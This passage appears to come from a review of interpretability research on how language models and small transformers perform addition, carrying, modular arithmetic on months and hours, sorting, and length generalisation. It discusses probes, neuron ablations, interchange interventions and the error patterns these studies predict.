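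On similar pairs, Llama-3-8B gave exactly the expected answer in 51% of swaps of the ones column, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates for the larger Llama were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. Most failed swaps did not change the wrong column, so the columns seem to be largely separate. But the groups included, on average, about 60% of the MLP neurons in each layer of Llama-3-8B, which makes this a much less precise intervention than ablating a few neurons.

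The digits of a number are easy to find inside language models. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained probes that place each digit on its own circle of ten positions. In Llama-3-8B, these probes recovered every digit of a number correctly 91% of the time, while a probe that placed the whole number on a circle of 2,000 positions was right less than 1% of the time. When they rotated a digit halfway around its circle, which should change 375 into 325, the result was exactly the intended number in only 10–15% of cases, though about half the results were close. The model uses these circles, but probably has other representations of the number too.

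### Six months after August

The fullest account so far of how a language model adds comes from questions that aren't written as sums, such as which month is six months after August. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. Language models represent the months on a circle, with December next to January, so the model could instead have moved six places round the circle, as a network trained on addition modulo 12 would.

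The researchers first used distributed alignment search to find where Llama combined the two parts of the question. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the starting month or the number of months and get the expected answer more than 95% of the time. Just after it, swapping the starting month worked far less often, but they could swap the result. The same change occurred at layer 18 with weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. A circle of months did not reliably appear at the final position until layers 22 to 25, which is too late to have produced the result.

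Swaps between tasks then showed that the result was a sum that Llama had not yet converted to a month. Putting the state from 6 + 8 into any question about months should give February. At layer 18, these swaps worked about as often as Llama answered questions about months correctly without a swap. Putting the state from "six months after August" into an addition problem should give 14. This worked in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never produced the name of a month. Llama still represented 9 and 21 differently at this point, although both correspond to September.

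This also explains some of the model's mistakes. Llama often gets questions like "twenty months after October" wrong. When Feucht and colleagues moved its internal state on such questions into an addition problem, it gave the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of cases. In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month.

These swaps are stronger evidence than the one that produced a false carry in Llama. The searches allowed only rotations, and each used a single task, so none of them could have been fitted to turn 14 into February. The swaps' success would be hard to explain unless both tasks use the same code for numbers.

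### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues traced much of the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer. They form groups that respond with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group adds its output to a circle with the same period. Much of the work took place at Goodfire, whose explanation of it, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, compares this to a residue number system, which stores a number as a set of remainders. Each group can work out its remainder without a carry from another group. For 6 + 8, the group with period 5 adds remainders of 1 and 3 to get 4, and the group with period 10 adds 6 and 8 and also gets 4, the remainder when 14 is divided by 10.

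Llama's neurons are well suited to this because each one calculates two values, both weighted sums, and multiplies them after passing one through a simple function. In one neuron with period 5, the first value is high when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the second is high when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. The neuron therefore responds to six hours after 15:00, and the result, 21, also leaves a remainder of 1. This is one entry in a small table of remainders, like Claude's entry for numbers that end in 6 and 9. On months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons had one value that depended on the starting point and another that depended on the amount to add. On ordinary addition problems, both values depended on both numbers in every neuron.

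In principle, the circle with period 100 is enough to identify any number up to 99. But as in the modular addition network, one large circle barely separates neighbouring numbers, and the other circles widen the margin. If the circles give scores in the same way as they do there and all count equally, which is simpler than what Llama really does, the totals are:

| Circles used | Right answer | One away | Twenty away |
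|---|---|---|---|
| 100 only | 1 | 0.998 | 0.31 |
| All except 2 | 5 | 4.06 | 2.50 |
| All six | 6 | 3.06 | 3.50 |

Removing the circle with period 2 should make the model confuse neighbouring numbers. When Feucht and colleagues removed the two neurons in that group, one for odd results and one for even, the probability did move to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity. The circles also explain the answers that were 100 too high. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle, and Llama needs something else to distinguish them, such as a rough estimate of size.

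The steering experiment is the weakest part of the evidence. Feucht and colleagues trained probes to find the six circles in ordinary sums, then used them to set a new total while Llama answered questions about months, weekdays and hours. This changed the answers as expected, but only after they enlarged the circles to ten times their normal size. Goodfire admits that this leaves the account "compelling, but incomplete".

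### A replication, and what it failed to break

Nikolay Yudin, an independent researcher, repeated parts of the study with his own code in *Algorithms in a real LLM* (2026). He found the same six periods at layer 18. Steering with probes trained on sums produced the intended answer 60% of the time for addition, 55% for weekdays and 65% for months. Steering worked best at five times the normal size rather than ten.

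He then removed the twelve directions (a sine and a cosine for each period) that the probes had found. If Llama depended on them, it should hardly have been able to add:

| Study | Removed at layer 18 | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feucht and colleagues | The 28 neurons | Addition | 95% | 24% |
| Feucht and colleagues | All the other MLP neurons | Addition | 95% | 86% |
| Yudin | The 12 probe directions | Addition | 92% | 86% |
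| Yudin | The 12 probe directions | Months | 66% | 62% |
| Yudin | The 12 probe directions | Weekdays | 69% | 67% |

The two sets of results are compatible. Removing the neurons stops them from writing the sum anywhere, while removing twelve directions erases only what the probes could read in those directions. Yudin trained new probes on what was left and found more circles of similar quality. He repeated the process, and the circles disappeared only after he had removed about 36 directions. Llama seems to keep several copies of the sum, so the circles Feucht and colleagues steered with are only one of its representations.

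Some of Yudin's other results are harder to reconcile. He reports that removing the circles from layer 18 alone, with newly trained probes, cut accuracy on weekdays from 69% to about 25%, although the first removal at that layer had cut it only to 67%. Removing circles from eight layers at once left accuracy at 29%, slightly higher than removing them from one. He doesn't explain the difference, and until someone does, the claim that each layer has its own essential copy is much less secure than the finding that the first twelve directions are dispensable.

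### One neuron with three names

Nikankin and colleagues mention a neuron in Llama-3-8B's first layer that responds to numbers that leave a remainder of 8 when divided by 10, such as 8, 18 and 28. Taken alone, it detects a simple pattern that covers a tenth of all numbers, so it is reasonable to call it part of a heuristic. It could also be part of a residue method, together with detectors for the other nine remainders. Because these numbers all have 8 in the ones column, the neuron would fit just as well into a circuit for that digit.

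The names therefore depend partly on what the researchers were looking for. Nikankin and colleagues left 10 off their list of divisors because they already counted last digits as digit patterns. *Modular Arithmetic* reports a small survey of neurons in its digit circuits that found the same kinds of detector, including one for even results in the ones circuit and one for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds circuit. The paper suggests that some heuristics may be fragments of digit circuits.

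A method can still be an algorithm if its parts are heuristics. Column addition relies on facts that each cover only one pair of digits, such as "7 + 4 ends in 1". It is an algorithm because it has a fact for every pair and a fixed way of combining them. Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics work in no particular order, but that doesn't rule out an algorithm either. The modular addition network adds up scores from five frequencies, and their order makes no difference.

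A collection of simple detectors is an algorithm if it would give the right answer for every sum in some range when each detector worked perfectly. The same test applies to the modular network's approximate parts. Claude combines two clues, the sum's rough size and its last digit, and this method would pass if accurate detectors for both covered every sum up to 198. If no neuron detected sums that end in 3, some answers would be wrong however well the other neurons worked, and the collection would be a bag of heuristics.

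Nikankin and colleagues looked for holes of this kind in Llama-3-8B by comparing 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. More heuristics applied to the problems it got wrong, although the researchers had expected fewer. The wrong answers seemed to come from detectors that failed to respond when they should have, or gave the right answer too little support. The sample is small, but the results look more like those of a complete method with unreliable parts than those of a collection of heuristics with gaps.

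GPT-J's parts are too unreliable to add accurately across the full range of numbers. The model gets about 80% of Kantamneni and Tegmark's problems right, with numbers up to 99, but only 23% of Nikankin and colleagues' additions, with numbers up to 300. Different prompts may explain some of this gap. Noise in individual neurons is probably not the whole problem. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to GPT-J's important neurons with smooth waves, the model recovered most of its performance but didn't improve, whereas the modular network did improve when researchers removed everything that wasn't part of its method.

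Coordination between the parts would be another sign of a method, because unrelated heuristics would be unlikely to write their results in matching places. In Feucht and colleagues' study, each group of neurons adds several arrows to the same circle, which combine to point at the right remainder. For 18 + 4, no single neuron points at 22 in every period. This is strong evidence of coordination, but only among 28 neurons in one layer. Nikankin and colleagues' set has 3,200 neurons spread over 16 layers, and they argue that circles are only part of a more complex mechanism. Many of the other neurons may just turn the finished sum into a token, but nobody has shown that they all do.

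### Where the five tests disagree

When GPT-J gives a wrong number, it is exactly ten too low 45.7% of the time and exactly ten too high 27.9% of the time. Subhash Kantamneni reports that he and Tegmark ruled out failure to carry as the cause. The errors go in both directions and become more common with larger numbers, as they would if the model combined a reliable last digit with a poor estimate of size. GPT-J also tends slightly towards smaller answers, which explains why it is more often too low.

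Levy and Geva found a similar pattern when they gave Llama-3-8B seven numbers to add. Most errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100, and in sums of four to eight numbers about 80% of them affected only one digit. For example, if the right answer was 833, the model was more likely to output 823 or 633 than 834. This rules out the explanation that the model estimates the sum and is slightly off. It doesn't show whether the model uses circles or digit circuits, because a fault in either can leave the last digit right and change another.

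The effort test provides almost no evidence here. The July 2026 study *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* gave three Llama models the same problems as symbols, Python code and word problems. In Llama-3-8B, a probe could first read most of the answers at layer 19 in all three formats. Feucht and colleagues likewise found the same layer at work in every task. A method that finds every remainder in parallel needs no extra steps for harder sums, so these results aren't evidence that Llama doesn't calculate.

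Removing the right neurons has selective effects, as with the pair of neurons for odd and even results. When Yudin removed directions instead, the remaining copies of the sum masked most of the effect.

The strongest evidence for a general method seems to come from transfer. Llama uses the same neurons for sums, months, weekdays and hours, and *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* reports that a core group is also shared across problems written in symbols, code and words. For problems that Llama-3-8B had solved in one notation but failed in another, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, while copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

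The repair is limited evidence of how the model found the answer, because both runs used the same numbers. The copied neurons help to write the answer, so they probably carried the finished answer with them, and the repair would have worked whatever method the model had used. The neurons' labels were also less stable than the neurons themselves. For addition, 53.9% of the neurons had the same heuristic labels in all three notations, and for the other operations no more than a quarter did. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama couldn't do explicit arithmetic modulo 12, even though it could answer questions about months, which have the same structure.

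Whether Llama uses intermediate results depends on which step we mean. When it counts months, the sum is clearly an intermediate result. Llama gets 14, a later step converts 14 to February, and changing the 14 changes the month. By this test, Llama counts months by a procedure that includes addition.

Within the addition itself, nobody has found a carry that passes from one column to the next in this way. *Modular Arithmetic* describes an attempt to find one in Llama-3-8B, using 347 + 231 = 578. The researchers replaced the activity of the ones-column neurons with their activity on 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. If those neurons also passed on the carry, the answer should have become 582, but the probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582. The ones digit changed and the tens digit mostly stayed the same, so any carry must come from elsewhere in the model, or the model must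 compute the tens digit without one.

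## Whether a known carrying mechanism predicts rare errors

Llama-3-8B writes 582 as a single token, so it produces all three digits at once. A model that writes one digit per token has to start with the leading digit. This is easy enough in 445 + 554 = 999, but in 445 + 555 = 1000, one more in the last column changes every digit of the answer. The ones digits add to 10 and carry 1 to the tens. The tens digits add to 9, and the carry makes 10, so they carry 1 to the hundreds, where the same thing happens. The model must therefore account for the last column before it can write the leading 1.

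Long chains of carries are rare, because a column passes along an incoming carry only when its digits sum to 9, which happens in one column in ten. In every other column, the digits alone determine whether it sends a carry to the left. An adder that can't follow long chains will therefore be right nearly all the time on short numbers. But someone who knows how many columns it takes into account should be able to predict which sums it will get wrong without testing any.

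### An adder that sees two columns to the right

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums of two five-digit numbers, with one token per digit. They found that its three attention heads do different jobs. To produce the thousands digit of an answer, the network combines three results:

| Column | What a head works out | Possible results |
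|---|---|---|
| Thousands | The last digit of the column's sum | 10 |
| Hundreds | Whether the digits sum to 10 or more, exactly 9, or less | 3 |
| Tens | Whether the digits sum to 10 or more | 2 |

The MLP turns these results into a digit. There are 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, and Quirke and Barez think the MLP has memorized the right digit for each, though they did not test this. The network then repeats this one column to the right. For the first digits of the answer, it uses a somewhat different method, which they did not work out in detail.

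Three columns are enough for 45 + 55 = 100. The hundreds column is empty, the tens add to 9 and the ones add to 10, so the network can detect that a carry reaches the hundreds. In 445 + 555, the thousands column is empty, and the hundreds and tens each add to 9. The carry starts in the ones, outside these three columns, so the network should write 0 in the thousands place instead of 1. For the next digit, the three columns include the ones, so the network should correctly change the 9 in the hundreds to 0. A network that followed this method exactly would therefore answer 0 instead of 1000.

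The real network did well on sums like 45 + 55 and badly on sums like 445 + 555. Quirke and Barez measured its loss on these sums but did not list its wrong answers, so we don't know whether it makes this exact mistake. Their ablations also fit the account. On sums that need no carries, removing the head that adds the digits raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while removing either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08.

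Quirke and Barez write that analysis predicted the failure and experiments then confirmed it. The analysis seems to have been mostly a list of the subtasks that any adder must perform, combined with the fact that this one works from left to right, because they report the failure before they describe the heads. But the heads allow a more precise prediction. The method fails when a carry passes through two neighbouring columns that each sum to 9. In a five-digit sum, such a carry can start in the ones, tens or hundreds column, and the digits of a column sum to 10 or more 45% of the time, so the share of failing sums should be

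3 × 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.35%

Researchers who later reproduced the one-layer network found that it got 12,621 of a million sums wrong, or 1.26%. If those sums were random, the account of the heads predicts the error rate almost exactly. The separate method for the first digits may explain the small difference between the predicted and observed rates.

### What a second layer adds

The replication also tested ways to improve the network. Training it on more sums with long chains of carries made it learn faster but did not reduce its loss. Giving it four or five attention heads didn't help either. The smallest design that helped had two layers with three heads each. This is what one would expect if the original network had too few sequential steps of computation, rather than too little training on long carries.

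They then trained 46 small networks, most with two or three layers, to add, subtract or do both. They put rare cases in 60% of the training problems, for example by changing digits so that several columns summed to 9. Of the 46 networks, 29 got more than 99.99% of problems right, on numbers of up to 13 digits. The two-layer adders for five to ten digits each made at most two mistakes in a million sums.

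The accurate networks give each column one of three labels: "carry" if its digits sum to 10 or more, "no carry" if they sum to 8 or less, and "undecided" if they sum to 9. They then combine the labels by giving each undecided column the label of the nearest decided column to its right. In 445 + 555, the hundreds and tens columns are undecided and the ones column is labeled "carry", so all three columns carry and the answer starts with 1. In the four networks the researchers examined closely, swapping this combined label between sums changed the answer as the method predicts.

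For these networks, the mechanism predicts success on sums that a random test would almost never include. For example, they solve 555,555,555 + 444,444,448 = 1,000,000,003, where a carry from the ones column passes through eight columns whose digits add up to 9. Only about one in 220 million random nine-digit sums has a carry chain that long.

### Language models look about one column ahead

Language models learn addition from ordinary text, without added examples of chains of carries. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) studied addition in Mistral-7B and two sizes of Gemma 2, which write numbers one digit at a time. Just before the models wrote the first digit of a three-digit sum, probes could read that digit from their internal activity with high accuracy. The probes were less accurate on the tens digit, and they got the ones digit right less than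 24% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing.

From this, Baeumel and colleagues inferred that the models take account of only one column beyond the digit they are writing. If so, the models should have trouble with the first digit whenever the tens digits sum to 9, and only then. The researchers tested this on five sets of 100 sums, and scored the first digit:

| Kind of sum | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-2B |
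|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carries | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Carry stops at the tens | 236 + 125 = 361 | 100% | 99% | 96% |
| Carry starts in the tens | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Tens make 9, carry arrives | 246 + 155 = 401 | 77% | 94% | 68% |
| Tens make 9, no carry arrives | 256 + 142 = 398 | 71% | 80% | 75% |

The errors occur where the hypothesis predicts them. The hypothesis came from the probes, before the test was run, so this is a reasonable example of using internal evidence to predict which inputs will be difficult.

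The scores on those inputs are too high for a strict one-column limit, though. A model with no information about the ones column would have to guess in both of the last two rows, and its two scores should add up to about 100% however it guessed. Always assuming a carry, for instance, gives 100% in one row and 0% in the other. Mistral's scores add up to 148%, Gemma-2-2B's to 143% and Gemma-2-9B's to 174%. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2-9B tends to write the carry when it is uncertain, but then it would have got most of the last row wrong, and it scored 80% there. All three models must have some information about the ones column, even if it is too imprecise for a probe to identify the digit.

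An intervention on Gemma-2-9B gives better evidence for the one-column mechanism itself. Earlier work on separate adders for each digit had identified neurons for the tens column. Baeumel and colleagues copied these neurons' activity from 347 + 482, where the tens carry, into 347 + 231 = 578, where they don't. The probability that the model would start its answer with 5 fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of 6 rose by 48.8. So the tens neurons pass a carry to the hundreds digit, unlike the ones neurons in Llama-3-8B, which passed little or nothing to the tens. The effect is partial, though, and the researchers chose the cut-off for including neurons based on what worked best.

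Llama 3 got nearly all the sums in the table right. It writes three digits per token, so it should have difficulty where one token ends and the next begins. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, the last digit of the first token depends on a carry that starts two columns to its right. The 70-billion-weight version got this digit right in 48% of such sums, compared with 67% when the carry came from the next column and 79% when there were no carries. This supports the same account, although the 21% error rate without carries shows that the model has other problems too.

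### Predicted rates for two numbers and for more

Baeumel and colleagues also predicted how often the models should get the first digit right. They assumed that a model picks between the two possible carries at random whenever the next column leaves the matter open. Two digits can have 19 different sums, from 0 to 18, and only a sum of 9 leaves it open, so they calculated

(18 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 19 = 97.4%

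The calculation treats all 19 sums as equally likely, but with random digits 9 is the most common, coming up 10% of the time. Using that frequency lowers the prediction to 95%. Without worked examples in the prompt, the observed figures were 92.2% for Gemma-2-2B, 94.0% for Mistral and 98.8% for Gemma-2-9B. The researchers describe their prediction as an upper limit, but Gemma-2-9B exceeds it on either calculation.

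Adding more numbers allows carries larger than 1, so more column sums leave the outgoing carry undecided. With four numbers, a column can receive a carry of up to 3, so the carry it produces is uncertain when its own digits sum to 7, 8 or 9, or to 17, 18 or 19, and so on. The predicted accuracy on the first digit falls to 87.8% for four numbers and about 55% for ten. Baeumel and colleagues report that the models' accuracy on that digit followed this decline closely, dropping below it only with about eight numbers or more. Accuracy on whole answers fell much more. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Llama-3-8B gets 99.2% of sums of two numbers right, 59.5% of sums of four and 25.9% of sums of five.

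This looks like a striking confirmation, but most of the predicted decline comes from the random choice and not from the one-column limit. Suppose the tens digits of four numbers sum to 7. The column carries a 1 only if the ones digits sum to 30 or more, which four random digits do about 2% of the time. Anyone who saw only the tens column could assume there was no carry and nearly always be right. The last two columns below give the chance of getting the carry out of the tens right, with random digits:

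| Numbers added | Prediction of Baeumel and colleagues | Random choice | Choosing the likelier carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 95% | 95.5% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 90% | 96.6% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 85% | 95.1% |
| 5 | 82.6% | 80% | 95.1% |

A model that looked one column ahead and guessed sensibly would hardly get worse as more numbers were added. The models may guess badly, perhaps because they have seen few sums of four or five numbers, or long lists may be hard for them for some other reason. The mechanism predicts which sums of two numbers are difficult, but it doesn't by itself explain why accuracy declines with more numbers.

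### Carries in longer sums

Larger models also tend to go wrong around borderline carries. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked several models from 2024 and 2025 for just the answers to 10,000 sums of two numbers with up to 100 digits each. They looked at the first wrong digit in each answer and at the column to its right. They call it a close carry error if the digit is one too high when the column to its right adds up to 9, or one too low when that column adds up to exactly 10. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were close carry errors. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often misaligned the two numbers, as if one had shifted by a digit or more, which no theory of carrying would predict.

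The close carry errors behaved like independent slips. If a model goes wrong at each borderline column with probability p, it should get a sum with n such columns right with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 5%, for example, a model would get a sum with 15 borderline columns right 46% of the time. Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 borderline columns and counted how many of those columns each model got through before its first mistake. The counts often fitted the formula well, with the best fit for Gemma 3 27B, although several models made fewer mistakes than expected at the last borderline column.

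These results are compatible with a one-column lookahead but don't establish it. Bie and colleagues' totals include any carry that arrives from the right, so a column whose digits sum to 8 can total 9. A model that looked only at the two digits would handle that column correctly, since a sum of 8 never leads to a carry. Only about half of the borderline columns have digits that sum to 9. If the models fail equally often on the other half, they probably detect only roughly whether a column reaches ten, which is closer to estimation. Counting errors separately for the two kinds of column would settle this.

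Newer models may make fewer errors. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test updated in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got every multiplication right, including a product of two nine-digit numbers that no model had solved in May 2025. Multiplying numbers that long normally involves many carries, but the test does not measure accuracy on hundred-digit sums.

### A limited algorithm or an approximation

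Quirke and Barez's one-layer network follows a fixed set of steps. If its parts worked perfectly, and its first digits followed the same rule, it would be right on every five-digit sum in which no carry passes through more than one column whose digits add up to 9. This range is unusual because it depends on how the digits line up rather than on the size of the numbers, but anyone can check whether a sum belongs to it. The network therefore has an algorithm with a limited range, by the definition used so far. Its method also differs from estimation. An estimate of 445 + 555 might be 990 or 1010, but this method gives 0 instead of 1000.

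On the strictest view, the network computes an operation other than addition that agrees with addition on 98.65% of five-digit sums, much as quus agrees with plus on small numbers. This is correct, but it puts the network in the same class as one that makes random mistakes on 1.35% of sums. The difference matters to users, who could look for neighbouring columns of 9 and send those sums to a calculator with the first network, but would have to check every answer from the second.

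If computing means having internal steps that match an algorithm, whether the network computes depends on which algorithm is meant. The network's heads match a shortened form of column addition, in which a carry travels at most two columns. They match full column addition only where the two algorithms agree. An interchange intervention could test which one the network uses. In 445 + 555, removing the carry from the ones column should change the thousands digit if the network does full column addition, but not if it uses the shortened form.

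Mistral and the Gemma models are better candidates for a mixture. They have a carry from the next column and some weaker information about the column after that. For 246 + 155 = 401, a model that wrongly starts with 3 often continues to 391, and for 256 + 142 = 398, one that wrongly starts with 4 often continues to 400. Baeumel and colleagues think the models produce the nearest number they can still reach. A person who forgot the carry from the ones would also get 391, so that answer doesn't require their explanation. The 400 is harder to explain as a faulty procedure, since a person who added a carry that wasn't there would have written 408.

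## Whether the mechanism predicts accuracy on longer inputs

The training data for Mistral and the Gemma models probably included many three-digit sums, and the small adders were trained on numbers as long as those in their tests. Length generalisation, which means staying correct on inputs longer than any seen in training, is a harder test of a method. A network that makes no mistakes at the training length can still fail on longer inputs, and the clearest example comes from sorting.

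### Two ways to sort a list

In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to sort 16 different whole numbers. Each network had two layers with one attention head per layer, and the networks differed mainly in their random starting weights. The networks that learned the task sorted lists of 16 perfectly.

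The researchers then removed the attention part of the second layer. Almost every network either kept sorting perfectly or got almost no lists right. Gatmiry and colleagues call the first kind single-stage and the second two-stage. On longer lists, the intact two-stage networks stayed almost perfect, while the single-stage ones got steadily worse. This is surprising because one attention layer is enough for sorting, and many researchers expect simpler solutions to extend better.

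The explanation lies in how close together the numbers are. At each step, a network has to find the smallest number above the one it has just written. If a list contains K different numbers from 1 to N, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is (N + 1)/(K + 1), and a share K/N of the gaps are exactly 1. With numbers up to 256:

| Length of list | Average gap | Gaps of exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|
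| 16 (training) | 15.1 | 6% |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% |

A list of 16 has about one gap of 1 on average, so every network was trained on some close pairs, but almost never on a list full of them. Single-stage networks make mistakes on such lists even at the training length. Those trained on lists of 32 placed only 89% of the numbers correctly when all 32 were consecutive, which has about a 10⁻³⁹ chance of happening in a random training list. Two-stage networks made no mistakes on these lists.

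A single-stage network spreads its attention over several numbers above the current one, and its later parts select one of them. It attends to about 3.6 candidates at the training length and 8.7 on lists eight times as long. The first layer of a two-stage network attends to about 1.5 candidates at the training length and 3.1 on the longer lists.

Two-stage networks also divide the work between their layers. In most of them, the first layer can find the next number alone when the gap is 1, while the second takes over when the gap is large. For gaps in between, the first layer seems to give the second a rough upper limit. For example, if the network has just written 40 and the first layer attends to 52, the second searches between 40 and 52 and finds 47. When the researchers forced the first layer to attend to a number they chose, the second usually attended to a number between the current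 one and the chosen one.

Gatmiry and colleagues could also control which method a network learned by changing its starting weights. With equally large starting weights in both layers, 26% of networks became two-stage. When the second layer's starting weights were 30% larger, all of them became two-stage, and when the first layer's were 20% larger, all of them became single-stage. Accuracy on long lists mostly changed with the method, which is much better evidence that the method affects accuracy than a correlation among networks that happened to differ.

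But a second layer isn't necessary for accuracy on longer lists. Networks with two attention heads per layer could stay accurate when only the first layer did the sorting, and so could networks with one layer and two heads. Perhaps two heads divide the sorting between them as two layers do, but the experiments don't show this.

For finding the smallest number in a list, the result reverses. Gatmiry and colleagues trained networks on lists of 16 numbers up to 4,096, this time with repeats, and again got both kinds. Here the single-stage networks did better on longer lists. The two-stage ones go wrong when many numbers are close to the smallest, which becomes more common as lists grow. The single-stage ones have more trouble with repeated numbers, possibly because attention adds up over copies. If the smallest number has an attention score of a₁ and each of n copies of the next smallest has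 a₂, the smallest gets more attention than all the copies together only if

a₁ − a₂ > ln n

Ten copies therefore require a lead of 2.3, and a hundred copies a lead of 4.6.

### Every column rule, but no longer sums

Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained a tiny one-layer transformer on all 10,000 sums of two two-digit numbers, written like 49+07=056. These sums cover all 200 rules for adding a single column, with and without an incoming carry. The network got 92% of the sums right. Shintani then put a zero in front of each number, as in 049+007=0056, and accuracy on the same sums fell to 0.08%.

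The network identified digits by their position in the text, and the extra zeros, which would hardly matter to someone adding by columns, shift nearly all of them. He and Wu's learner that stored each symbol under its position would fail for the same reason. Four other ways of handling position left accuracy on the padded sums at or near zero. Training on both layouts raised that accuracy to 44% but lowered accuracy on the original layout to 59%.

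Shintani's networks then failed on real three-digit sums for another reason, getting less than 1% right. No sum in training exceeds 99 + 99 = 198, so the hundreds digit of the answer is 1 when the tens column carries and 0 when it doesn't. A network can treat that digit as a carry flag and never be wrong in training. On 241 + 320 = 561, such a network would write 0 instead of 5 as the hundreds digit. Shintani's networks strongly favoured the flag over the true digit.

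Adding more copies of the old sums barely helped. Adding examples aimed at the confusion reversed the preference, but accuracy still reached only 2.5% to 4.5%. The networks now often got the first two digits of the four-digit answer right and the last two wrong. Examples that taught the last digits together with the correct first digits reduced these errors. Most of the remaining errors were in the tens digit, which tended to be too low when the tens column didn't carry and too high when it did.

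| Failure | Example of a test sum | Without the repair | With the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding shifts the digits | 049 + 007 | 0.08% | 44% |
| Hundreds digit used as a carry flag | 289 + 173 | 0.02% | 4.5% |
| Right first digits, wrong last digits | 289 + 173 | 42% | 70% |
| Tens digit too low or too high | 782 + 289 | 66% | 82% |

The comparisons start from different networks, and the last uses a larger one, so the final score in one row isn't the starting score in the next. Because all the repairs add training examples, the higher scores show what the network was missing but don't measure how well it can extend a method without those examples.

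The experiment rules out one explanation of the failure, that the training data lacked a rule for some column. It doesn't show that the network had learned the 200 rules as rules, because Shintani didn't trace the calculation inside the network. Even if the network had learned them, sums of a single length can't show whether it could apply them to the right digits and pass on the carries at other lengths.

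### Which procedures transformers can extend

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to predict which tasks a transformer will solve on inputs longer than those it was trained on. They used RASP, a programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer, and restricted it to operations they expected transformers to learn easily. The restricted version, RASP-L, has no loops and allows almost no arithmetic on positions, so a program can refer to the next position but not to the middle of the input. They conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training examples are varied enough that no shorter program fits them.

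A program can count from one number to another by finding the two limits in the prompt and checking the last number written. If that number is the upper limit, the program stops. Otherwise it adds one. Networks trained on counts of up to 50 numbers could count through 100 numbers almost perfectly. Networks trained to sort or to find the most common item also did well on inputs longer than those in training. Networks trained on ordinary addition did not, and did no better than chance on inputs five or more tokens longer than those in training.

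Addition is difficult in this language because carries move from right to left, while the network writes the answer from left to right, and because the network has to find the two digits that belong together. Zhou and colleagues removed both difficulties by writing the answer backwards and putting a matching letter before each digit, so that 54 + 37 = 91 became a5b4 + a3b7 with the answer b1a9. Most networks trained on more than 40 digits then solved 50-digit sums with the longest possible chain of carries. When the letters were kept but the answer was written in the usual order, networks could solve longer random sums, but they failed on sums with the longest carry chains until the researchers put many more long chains into the training data. In both cases, the letters told the network which digits to combine, so it didn't have to find the matching digits without help.

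Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the conjecture in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. Programs in their language, C-RASP, can count the earlier positions that meet a condition, compare these counts, and look at nearby positions. They can check whether a string has more a's than b's, but not whether the number of a's is odd. The theorem assumes an idealised learner that sees every input up to half the maximum length and picks nearly the simplest transformer that fits them all. Only finitely many algorithms are simple enough to be candidates. Each wrong one gives a wrong answer at some length, so once the training inputs cover all these lengths, only correct algorithms remain.

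This guarantee does not cover adding numbers of arbitrary length. When the input to a covered task is split between two people, the first can tell the second everything that matters in a message that grows by a fixed amount each time the input doubles in length. For addition, the second person needs every digit of the first number, so the message doubles in length when the input does. A network that adds must therefore gain layers, heads, numerical precision or some other capacity as the numbers get longer.

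In experiments on 17 simple pattern-recognition tasks, transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols were tested on strings of up to 150. As the theory predicted, they generalized to the longer strings on the 13 tasks that have a C-RASP program and failed on the other four. One of those four, checking whether the last symbol other than e is a b, would be trivial for a person. Huang and colleagues had tuned the training settings on lengths up to 100, so only the strings longer than that are a clean test. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports the same division with training lengths up to 200 and test lengths up to 500, across different random starts. According to *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025), older theories of what transformers can express don't separate the tasks this way.

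The theorem guarantees that some training length is enough but doesn't give that length. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved that no algorithm can compute such a length from the size of the program, even for transformers with two layers. Their proof uses whole-number equations, such as x·y = z. For any system of these equations, they construct a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the counts of its letters solve the system. If someone could compute a sufficient length, they could check every string up to that length to find out whether the system has a solution. Mathematicians have proved that no general method can determine this for every system.

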